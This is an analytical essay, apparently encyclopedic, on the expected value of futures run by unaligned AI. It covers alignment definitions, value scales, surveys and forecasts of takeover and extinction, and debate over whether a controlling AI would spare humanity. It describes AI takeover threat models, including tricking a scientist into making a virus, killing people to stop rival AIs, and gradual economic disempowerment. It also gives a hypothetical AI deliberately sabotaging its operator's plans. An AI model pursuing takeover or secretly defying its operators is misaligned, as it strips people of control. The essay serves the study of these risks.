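# The Expected Value of Futures in Which Advanced AI Does Not Share Human Interests

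## What is being estimated: the outcomes and the scale of value

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day have more power over the world than people do, and their goals may not be the ones their makers or users intended. An AI with unintended goals is called "unaligned" or, by many writers, "misaligned". Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how bad a future run by unaligned AIs would be. Some expect the AIs to waste nearly everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could have achieved. Others think the AIs might build something worth having, with or without people there to share it.

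Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers one way to handle the disagreement. An analyst lists the ways the future could go, estimates how probable each one is, decides how good or bad each would be, and combines the figures into an expected value. Nobody can measure these inputs, and the people who publish numbers often call them guesses. The exercise is still useful because two people who both call unaligned AI a catastrophe may have different outcomes in mind. One may expect everyone to die, while the other expects people to live comfortably but no longer decide anything, and considers that just as bad.

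### Two senses of "aligned"

Writers on AI use "aligned" in a narrow sense and a broad one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the narrow sense in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because the definition concerns its motive. Learning more about the operator's tastes would improve its help but not its alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property by the more exact name "intent alignment".

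It is hard to say what "trying" means for a machine. Christiano warns against assuming that a system's goal is the objective its developers trained it on. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, yet people want many other things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, uses "alignment" more broadly. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes the problem as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea", and a later version of the article refers to good outcomes in the real world. Under this definition, an AI that had good intentions but wrecked the world would not count as aligned.

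An AI can also fail the narrow test and pass the broad one. Suppose a dictator orders an AI system to plan the destruction of a neighbouring people, but training has given the system a strong aversion to killing, which the dictator's engineers neither intended nor noticed. The system deliberately hands over plans that will not work, and the attack never happens. It fails the narrow test because it was not trying to do what its operator wanted, but the world is better off. An obedient system would have passed with terrible results, which is one reason to doubt that matching human wishes is the right target at all. Dale and Saad raise that doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

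"Unaligned" is used here in the narrow sense, meaning that an AI has goals nobody intended it to have. The future under such an AI could still be good or bad, which would be mostly ruled out by the broad sense, since an AI whose rule turned out well would then count as aligned by definition.

### Expected value

The expected value of an uncertain future is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value:

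EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The probabilities must add up to 1. In an example with invented numbers, an unaligned AI has taken power and only two outcomes are possible. There is an 80% chance that it fills space with machinery in which nobody experiences anything, which is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it builds a civilisation half as good as the best one possible, which is worth 0.5. The expected value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

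If the machinery contains a little suffering, so that the likelier outcome is worth −0.1, the sum becomes −0.08 + 0.1 = 0.02. This slight change in the value of the likelier outcome reduces the total by four fifths. Assessments of unaligned futures are often this sensitive, so it matters a good deal where the zero of the scale is set.

### The value scale

On the value scale, an empty universe is 0, a near-best future is 1, and futures worse than an empty universe are negative. The scale measures impersonal value, meaning how good the future is as a whole, regardless of who lives in it. It therefore covers distant galaxies as well as Earth.

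*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), written by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research group Forethought, examines how hard it is to reach a future that achieves most of its potential, which they call eutopia. The paper uses gambles to define how much better one future is than another. For example, eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than having that other future for certain.

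The same idea fixes every point on the scale. A future scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 30% chance of a near-best future and a 70% chance of an empty universe. To score a future worse than an empty universe, we consider a lottery between that future and a near-best one, and find the odds that make the lottery exactly as good as an empty universe. If the odds are even, the bad future scores −1. If the near-best future needs a 75% chance, the bad future scores −3. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views don't allow comparisons like these. For example, someone who thinks that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme torture would say that no lottery with a chance of such torture is as good as an empty universe.

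Moorhouse and MacAskill use near-term extinction as the zero point on their scale of value. An empty universe is a safer zero point when AI causes the extinction, because the AI may survive and do something good or bad with what people left behind.

The zero point on the scale of value doesn't affect the choice between two policies, because adding the same amount to the value of every outcome changes both expected values by that amount. It does affect claims about fractions of value. For example, the claim that an unaligned AI would destroy 90% of the future's value has no meaning until someone specifies what a future with zero value would be like.

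The zero point also matters in models that omit terms assumed to equal zero. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) counts both takeover by misaligned AI and human extinction among the "roughly zero-value futures". This lets him use a simple model, summarised in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, in which the value of the future is the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. The model leaves out futures without survival because they are assumed to be worth about zero.

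To see what hangs on this, leave other disasters aside and write S for the probability of human control, meaning a future steered by people or by successors whom people chose. Let F be the value of the future under human control and U its value under unaligned AI. The full expression is

EV = S × F + (1 − S) × U

and raising S by a small amount d is worth d × (F − U). For illustration, set F at 0.5 and let some safety measure raise S by five percentage points. If U is 0, the measure is worth 0.025. If U is 0.25, it is worth half as much, and if U is −0.5 it is worth twice as much. The case for preventing an unaligned future therefore depends on the value of that future as well as on its probability.

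A score close to 0 can also mislead because a world with that score need not be barren. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that our own world, even with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. The joy in such a world would be real, and would seem small only in comparison with what a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies might achieve.

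### Four classes of outcome

Unaligned futures fall into four classes:

- A: everyone dies, and a civilisation of AIs follows.
- B: people survive in comfort but without power.
- C: people survive poor and marginalised, so that nobody with power needs their work or their consent.
- D: the outcome is worse than an empty universe.

Whether a future belongs in class D depends only on its value, unlike classes A, B and C, which depend on what happens to people. Any future with a negative score therefore goes into D, whether the humans in it are dead or living comfortably.

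Each class also leaves open what the AIs do with the rest of the reachable universe. They could treat distant galaxies the same way whether they had killed everyone on Earth or made them all rich. The galaxies will usually count for more on the value scale because they have room for much more good or harm. The people alive at the time would weigh these outcomes very differently, and an assessment that reports only the impersonal score will leave out most of what they stand to lose.

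Class A differs from other ways of dying out because something may be left that goes on using the planet and the stars. An asteroid large enough to kill all complex life would leave nobody to use them, so the value of the result would be at or near 0. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett emphasises this contrast in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where he points out that human civilisation would be replaced by an AI civilisation rather than an empty universe. Extinction by AI can therefore be better than extinction by asteroid if the AIs' civilisation has worth, or worse if the AIs cause suffering or take over regions that some other species would have used well.

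Class B is the least familiar of the four. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that strips humanity of power and creates a future of near-zero value, yet conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. The essay counts this as an existential catastrophe, meaning the lasting loss of nearly all the value the future could have had, even though humanity survives. It is a catastrophe because of what the AI does with everything outside the humans' reserve. The same humans could live the same lives in a future of great value if the AI built something good elsewhere.

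Classes B and C do not require a violent takeover. Takeover means AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's wishes, suddenly or by force. Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of control over their society and future, which can happen through ordinary law and commerce. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to integrate into society and press for legal rights. Once the law treats them as persons, they can take jobs and exchange their labour for property. He thinks people may well gain from this, since trade can benefit both sides.

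He may be right about the gains. But if AIs did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, they could come to own most wealth and might then gain political influence, all without violence or breaking the law. People with land or shares could then live very well on the returns but make no important decisions, which is class B. People with only their labour to sell could end up in class C.

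### The seven bins of Soares and Bensinger

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, instead sorted futures into seven bins by value alone. The bins apply to the part of the universe that a civilisation from Earth could in principle reach before cosmic expansion or the defended borders of advanced aliens stopped it.

| Bin | Definition | Place on the value scale |
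|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about | About 0.95 or higher |
| Weak utopia | The future falls more than 5% short, but is at least as good as reachable space full of glorious civilisations of merely human minds, whose lives are safer and more fulfilling than ours | Positive, below about 0.95 |
| Pretty good | Worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as reachable space full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | Positive |
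| Conscious meh | Worse than "pretty good" but no worse than emptiness, with a lot of conscious experience | 0 or somewhat above |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience; for example, all matter turned into tiny, pointless molecular shapes | 0 or somewhat above |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than emptiness, but short of strong dystopia | Negative |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | The bottom of the scale |

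The two dystopia bins together make up class D. Futures in classes A, B and C could in principle fall into any of the five remaining bins. For example, if an AI kept eight billion people happy on Earth and turned everything else within reach into machinery without experience, that future would belong to class B and to the "unconscious meh" bin, because Earth is such a small part of the whole. It is therefore useful to describe an unaligned future by both its class and its bin.

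Soares attached rough probabilities to the bins for several scenarios, including misaligned AI. He and Bensinger meant a superintelligent AI "that isn't aligned with what we'd ideally want", which is closer to the broad sense of alignment than to Christiano's narrow one. Their scenario excludes an AI with unintended goals that happens to do exactly what humanity would ideally have chosen, though such an AI is unaligned in the narrow sense. Anyone who uses their figures has to account for this difference.

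### How the question arose

Early writing on the subject gave every unaligned future a value of about zero. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claimed that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth". He said he would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to share, but argued that one would not arise by itself. A mind with almost all human values, but without our dislike of repetition, might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. This claim, that slightly wrong goals would lose nearly all of the future's value, is called value fragility. If it holds, every unaligned outcome counts as about 0 in the expected value unless it is worse than emptiness.

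In a 2018 essay, Christiano questioned whether futures with unaligned AI should be assigned zero value. He wrote that a universe full of AIs that achieve their goals might be good because the AIs want what we want, or because their flourishing on their own terms is good in itself. He guessed that the second possibility would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI, but added that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

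He also proposed calling an AI a "good successor" if handing it the world is better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has a value of 0, the AI's future must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI's. Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would meet this standard. He still strongly preferred to build aligned AI, which leaves people time to think before they do anything irreversible.

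In April 2024, Barnett went further in disputing the older view, arguing that unaligned AIs are not clearly worse than the alternatives if one simply adds up welfare. The low estimate has persisted. A year later, MacAskill grouped AI takeover with extinction. *Losing the Future*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the pessimistic case but adds an explicit guess that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent" chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a still lower chance that it would care about happy experiences. Those odds leave more room for value than the 2009 wording did, but the page still describes galaxies filled with the smallest brains capable of pleasure as probably a tragedy compared with the richer future they would displace.

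### Decisions and ethical views

The most contested decision that depends on this estimate is how fast to develop AI. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but it also postpones whatever cures and wealth advanced AI would bring, so some people die who might have lived. How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how much worse an unaligned future would be than one under human control. Barnett says his answer is a big reason he is not very sympathetic to pausing or slowing AI. Funders face a similar choice between work that prevents AI takeover and work that improves the futures people would make for themselves. Christiano suggested that if alignment proves too difficult, building an unaligned AI that would make a good successor is a plausible plan B.

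Each of these decisions depends on a view about what makes an outcome good as well as on a forecast, and people disagree about which view is right. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, no matter who has that welfare. On the person-affecting view, what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness. On a species-preserving view, the survival of humankind matters in addition to the lives of individual humans.

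Anyone who counts the welfare of AIs also has to decide which AIs are moral patients, beings whose welfare or wishes matter for their own sake. Some utilitarians require consciousness, while others think having preferences is enough. A civilisation of unconscious machines with firm goals would be worth nothing to the first group but might be worth a great deal to the second. The species-preserving view does not depend on that question. Barnett says someone who held this view would accept a hundred-year delay in a cure for ageing, and the billions of deaths that would result, if the delay lowered the probability of human extinction by one percentage point.

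## Estimating how likely each outcome is

Calculating an expected value requires a probability for every outcome. Published probabilities of disaster from AI range from well under 1% to 99.9%, the figure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Much of this spread is real disagreement, but some of it arises because people are estimating different things. One person's 20% may be the chance that AI takes over, and another's may be the chance that everybody dies.

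### A chain of probabilities

For an unaligned AI to take over and leave nobody alive, people must build AI powerful enough to do it, AI must gain lasting control, and everyone must then die. The probability of the whole sequence is a product:

P(takeover and extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(takeover | powerful AI) × P(extinction | takeover)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

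Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that people build such an AI this century, a 25% chance that AI takes over if they do, and a 40% chance that everyone dies if it takes over. The chance of a takeover is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. The chance of a takeover that kills everyone is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, which leaves a 12% chance that AI takes over and some people survive.

Someone with these beliefs could honestly describe the danger as 25%, 20%, 40% or 8%, depending on how they understood the question. A reader who took the 20% for the chance of extinction would overestimate it by a factor of two and a half. A reader who took the 8% for the chance that everyone dies once an AI is in control would underestimate it by a factor of five. The second error would distort estimates of U, the value under unaligned AI, because U covers only futures in which the takeover has happened. In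 this example, futures with survivors should carry 60% of the weight in U, but the misreading would give them 92%.

The product leaves out extinction without a takeover, which could happen if people used an obedient AI to design a pathogen. Published figures for "extinction from AI" often include such cases, so they can't replace the 8% without adjustment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a longer chain of steps in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he settled on a figure above 10%, while reviewers who used the same model reached different probabilities. Modest disagreements about each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If one person gives each of five steps 80% and another gives each 60%, their totals are 33% and 8%.

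Even the chance that people build powerful AI depends heavily on its definition. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asked in December 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey, reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the year was 2098. The probability of "powerful AI by 2070" could therefore be above or below 50%, depending on which definition an analyst uses.

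### The surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In one version of a question, it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers to this version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

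AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question. Portfolio reports that 51% of these people gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

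Answers changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them move up to the next round number.

The low response rate could matter more. In the discussion attached to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano considered what would follow if researchers worried about AI had been three times as likely as other researchers to answer the 2023 survey. The true share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome would then be about 20%, which is still substantial, rather than the roughly 40% the survey suggested.

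The fourth survey's organisers think it probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it drew on. The survey's answers also predate every AI system released in 2025 and 2026.

Large language models give similar numbers, but they add little evidence. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably reflecting what people have written, so averaging their answers with the surveys would count some of the same opinions twice.

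### What a joint question can show

The AI Impacts question covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment, and respondents have to decide what counts as similarly severe. The hypothetical person above gives 8% to a takeover with no survivors and 12% to a takeover with some. She'll answer 8% if she thinks a comfortable life without power is far less severe than extinction, and 20% if she thinks any lasting loss of control is just as bad. Two people with the same beliefs about what will happen could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of two and a half.

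She may also count outcomes in which no AI takes over. A dictator who used obedient AI to rule the world permanently would arguably have disempowered the human species, and "future AI advances" would have helped him do it. For these reasons, nobody can work out the chance of takeover, or the chance of extinction given takeover, from the joint answer alone.

Writers often leave out part of the question when they report survey estimates. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 14.4% as researchers' mean estimate in 2023 of "extinction risk within 100 years", but the question also covered severe disempowerment.

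AI Impacts has also asked a question better suited to an expected-value calculation. Respondents suppose that machines can outperform people at every task, then divide 100% among five descriptions of the long-run impact: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), good on balance, more or less neutral, bad on balance, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In 2022, the median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad". In 2023, 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

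This question assumes that powerful AI exists, so its answers should usually be higher than unconditional estimates of the same outcome. Like Soares and Bensinger's bins, it sorts futures by how good they are, but it gives respondents no common scale. One respondent might reserve "extremely bad" for extinction, while another might also apply it to a world where people are content but decide nothing. Someone who would welcome a civilisation of AIs might even put some cases of human extinction in a better category.

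Changing the audience can affect answers more than changing the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used a version of the joint question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered answers as ranges. More than two years had passed since the researchers gave their answers, so the gap between the two groups can't be treated as a measure of how opinion has changed.

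### Means and medians

The mean is well above the median in both AI Impacts surveys because nobody can answer below 0%, while a worried minority can answer 50% or 90%. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median would be 5% and the mean would be 16.2%, the same as in the 2023 results. If the most worried person answered 20% instead, the mean would fall to 7.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

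The answers to the fourth survey are skewed in the same way. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the answers fall between 0% and 1%, and another quarter between 25% and 100%. Hanania takes this as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything.

There is a good argument for using the mean to calculate an expected value. If an analyst thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right probability, the chance of the event is the average of their probabilities. But the mean gives a lot of influence to people who answered carelessly or misread the question. The median is less sensitive to those answers, but it ignores how worried the most worried respondents are. An analyst could reasonably use either, as long as they state which, but a result that changes sign between 5% and 16% is not very secure.

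The median estimates for each step also can't be multiplied together to get the median for the whole sequence. The median estimate for takeover times the median estimate for extinction given takeover might not equal the median estimate for both, because a different person may give the median estimate each time.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has questioned subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. In a tournament it reported in 2023, the median expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.4%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* also reports that experts gave a 12% chance, and superforecasters 2%, to a lesser catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of people within five years. Both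 groups thought such a catastrophe several times more likely than extinction, so they evidently expected most such disasters to leave survivors.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the lesser AI catastrophe again between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in a wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), this time requesting separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The estimates for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

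These figures support the idea that the danger depends on how capable AI becomes, which is why the chain starts with capability. They don't include a probability of extinction, and the catastrophe may not involve a takeover. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act in time.

In an earlier LEAP report, the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The report's wording made this look like the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect a fifth of her colleagues to describe it differently, so the 23% shouldn't be used to weight an average of the two figures. The Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing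 LEAP*.

"Catastrophe" can mean something much smaller still. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that catastrophes included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to privacy, so a severe but temporary financial loss would qualify even if nobody died.

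### Personal estimates

In 2023, Christiano published personal estimates of a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people (more than half) die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

Christiano's 20% can't be divided by his 22% to estimate how often he thinks a takeover would kill most people. The 20% includes deaths that have nothing to do with takeover, such as those in a war fought with new technology, and it has a ten-year limit that he did not put on the 22%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September 2026 as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He sounded more worried about the near future than before, but gave no new number in the quoted remark.

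That statement was one of many that month, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, supported him and gave his own figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, discussed the risk on the BBC, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The campaigning research group Palisade published interviews with people from the leading companies, including Neel Nanda and Geoffrey Irving, which the Czech site SMARTmania summarised in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds an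 estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Person | Event | Time limit or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | None stated | 22% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Most people die, from any cause | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| Katja Grace, head of the AI Impacts surveys | "Doom", including some futures with survivors | None stated | 19% |
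| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 0.4% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda, 2026 | Human extinction | None stated | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
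| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

A forecast's time limit is easily misstated. The *Los Angeles Times* article correctly reports that Hubinger was talking about the next decade, but its opening summary places the danger in "this decade", which would leave only about four years.

People also quote estimates without their conditions. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing, so an analyst using it to calculate the overall risk would also have to estimate how likely that is. If that chance were, hypothetically, 50%, his estimate would contribute 35 percentage points to the overall risk, and the analyst would have to add any risk from the case in which they do slow down.

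The people in the table are not a representative group either. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and notes that people with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed. Hinton said about his own estimate that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, argues that estimates differ so much because the evidence is weak, which leaves people's final estimates close to where they started. Some people start near 50% and ask for evidence that AI will not kill everyone, while others, including Garfinkel, start low and need to be persuaded to go higher. Climate scientists can test their models against past temperature changes, but the argument about AI relies on loose analogies and on present systems that may be very different from future ones. If he is right, the range from 0.4% to 50% partly reflects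 disagreement about where the burden of proof lies.

He also doubts that "losing control of the future" describes anything new. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting or that large states would arise, so in one sense people have never controlled their future. This makes it harder to estimate how likely a takeover is. An estimate is clearer if it specifies who could still overrule the AIs, and on which decisions, especially if people lose power gradually, without a takeover.

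### Whether an AI in control would kill everyone

None of the surveys above isolates the chance of extinction given takeover, so an assessment has to rely mostly on argument. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses historical cases, such as the effect of human intelligence on the world and the growth of corporations, as a starting point for estimating the chances of AI control and of extinction. Depending on how it combines the cases, the averages are about 16–26% for AI control over the resources people now hold, but only 0.03–4% for extinction caused by AI by 2070, which suggests that control may be much more likely than extinction. The comparisons are loose, since none of the past cases involves a mind much more capable than ours.

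Soares and Yudkowsky think extinction is by far the most likely result. In a September 2026 interview for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares said that he really did mean "the last human drawing the last breath". Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, it will kill everyone. They put the probability of takeover given powerful AI, and of extinction given takeover, close to 100%. They hope to keep the overall probability of extinction down by persuading people not to build such AI.

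People might die in the struggle for control. Thomas Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that a superintelligent AI might trick a scientist into making a deadly virus. Soares thought it might use an automated laboratory, without human help. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that a biological design is useless unless the sequence, temperature and order of assembly are all correct, and that such an attempt would more likely fail.

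Xing's objection weakens the case for a single quick attack that kills everyone. It does less to rule out a takeover by other means, or a war that kills many people but not everyone. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, and the same share today would be about 250 million people. Even a struggle ten times as deadly would leave most of humanity alive, so violence during a takeover would not by itself make extinction likely.

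An AI might also kill people after winning, to prevent them from building a rival. People who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the second could threaten the first in a way that no human army could. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to stop them, but it could also do so by confiscating advanced computer chips and monitoring laboratories. Its choice would depend on how many resources the monitoring would take and how much it minded killing people.

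The third danger is that people die as a side effect of industry. A civilisation of machines would have little need for breathable air or a mild climate, and it could build factories and power stations until the waste heat made Earth unliveable. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while human industry uses about 20. If machines on Earth released another 120,000 terawatts of heat, the planet would have to radiate twice as much energy into space. Radiated energy rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so by a rough calculation Earth would end up about 50 °C hotter. An industry starting from today's size would reach that level after about thirteen doublings, or thirteen years if it doubled every year. It would need a source of energy beyond the sunlight that reaches the ground, such as nuclear fusion.

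This could happen without the AI hating anybody, if it gave no weight to the people in the way.

#### The price of sparing people

The opposing argument starts from how little the AI would give up by leaving people alone. Earth intercepts sunlight as a disc about 6,371 km in radius, and at Earth's distance the Sun's light is spread over a sphere about 150 million km in radius. The disc has about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere's area, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could let Earth keep its usual daylight and still use more than 99.9999999% of the Sun's output. If the AI also used other stars, it would be giving up an even smaller share of its energy.

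*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that keeping humanity alive would take so few resources that AIs would do it even if they cared about people only very slightly. Such concern might come from training on human writing, or from partly successful attempts to give AI good values. The essay compares this to how most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. Once the AIs were strong enough, people would pose no threat to them, and guarding against human mischief would also take few resources.

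A reader of the essay suggests that an AI might also spare people as part of a trade, rather than out of concern for them. It might expect to meet aliens who care how it treated its makers, and want to show them that it could be trusted. Even a small chance of a reward from them would make this worthwhile for the AI, although nobody knows whether there would be any aliens to offer one.

Yudkowsky replies that even things that take few resources don't happen unless someone wants them to. He compares the sunlight that reaches Earth, 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, to a billionaire's pocket money. The same share of a $100 billion fortune is $45, and most people could not get $45 from a billionaire just by pointing out how little he would miss it. Another reader cites Yudkowsky's comparison as an objection to the essay.

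Those who expect AI to spare humanity answer that billionaires get more requests than they could grant, whereas an AI would be deciding the fate of one civilisation, the one that created it. They add that rich people give large sums to causes that bring them no profit, and that governments pay to protect endangered species. A similar fraction of AIs' resources, they argue, would be enough to keep people alive. Their opponents point to the species that people drove to extinction anyway, and to what happened to many indigenous peoples when stronger societies wanted their land, even though people in those societies often had some concern for the victims.

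How much the AI gives up by sparing humans also depends on when it has to do so. The fraction of sunlight applies to a mature civilisation with machinery all around the Sun. The AI's first factories would probably be on Earth, where the people are, and moving industry into space before it damaged the climate might set back the AI's growth by years. An impatient AI could value human survival at far more than the equivalent of the billionaire's $45 and still be unwilling to accept the delay. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* itself treats the transitional period, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, as the time when catastrophe or extinction is most likely.

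Yudkowsky's analogy is therefore persuasive if an AI has no concern for people at all, but if it has any lasting concern, so is the argument that it would spare them because doing so would take few of its resources. It is still disputed whether training on human material would give an AI such a concern, and what the fact that it had taken over would imply about its goals.

#### How many people would die

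Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, takes a position between these two in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt also says that moderate disagreements about these estimates should probably not change what people do. In his examples, one person expects 25% of people to die and another expects 90%, or one puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at 90%. These figures are not his own estimates.

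The expected death toll and the chance of extinction are separate quantities. If a takeover is certain to kill exactly half of humanity, the expected toll is 50% and the chance of extinction is zero. If it has an even chance of killing everyone or nobody, both are 50%.

John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt mainly on this point. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he argues that people would probably fight back rather than let industry gradually kill them. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. His probabilities imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. Like Greenblatt, he thinks their disagreement would not change most people's decisions.

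They are right if the only decision is whether to try to prevent a takeover, because almost everyone who expects one to kill a quarter of humanity would want to prevent it. But the difference matters to someone weighing that danger against the benefits of getting advanced AI sooner. With the invented 20% chance of takeover used earlier, an expected toll of 25% of humanity gives each person a 5% chance of dying in a takeover, and a toll of 90% gives each person an 18% chance. On the impersonal value scale, where distant galaxies account for most of the value, the same change might make hardly any difference.

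It can also be unclear who has survived. Some writers suggest that an AI would use the fewest resources to preserve humanity if it scanned everyone's brain, cleared the planet for industry, and recreated the people later, as software or in new bodies. An AI might even keep only genetic data and cultural records, and start a new human population from those. Under that plan, everyone now alive would die, though humankind would continue. Analysts who estimate "extinction given takeover" have to specify how they count such a case, since they could put it in class A for the people who died or in class B for the ones who came after.

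## Valuing the lives of people who survive without power or paid work

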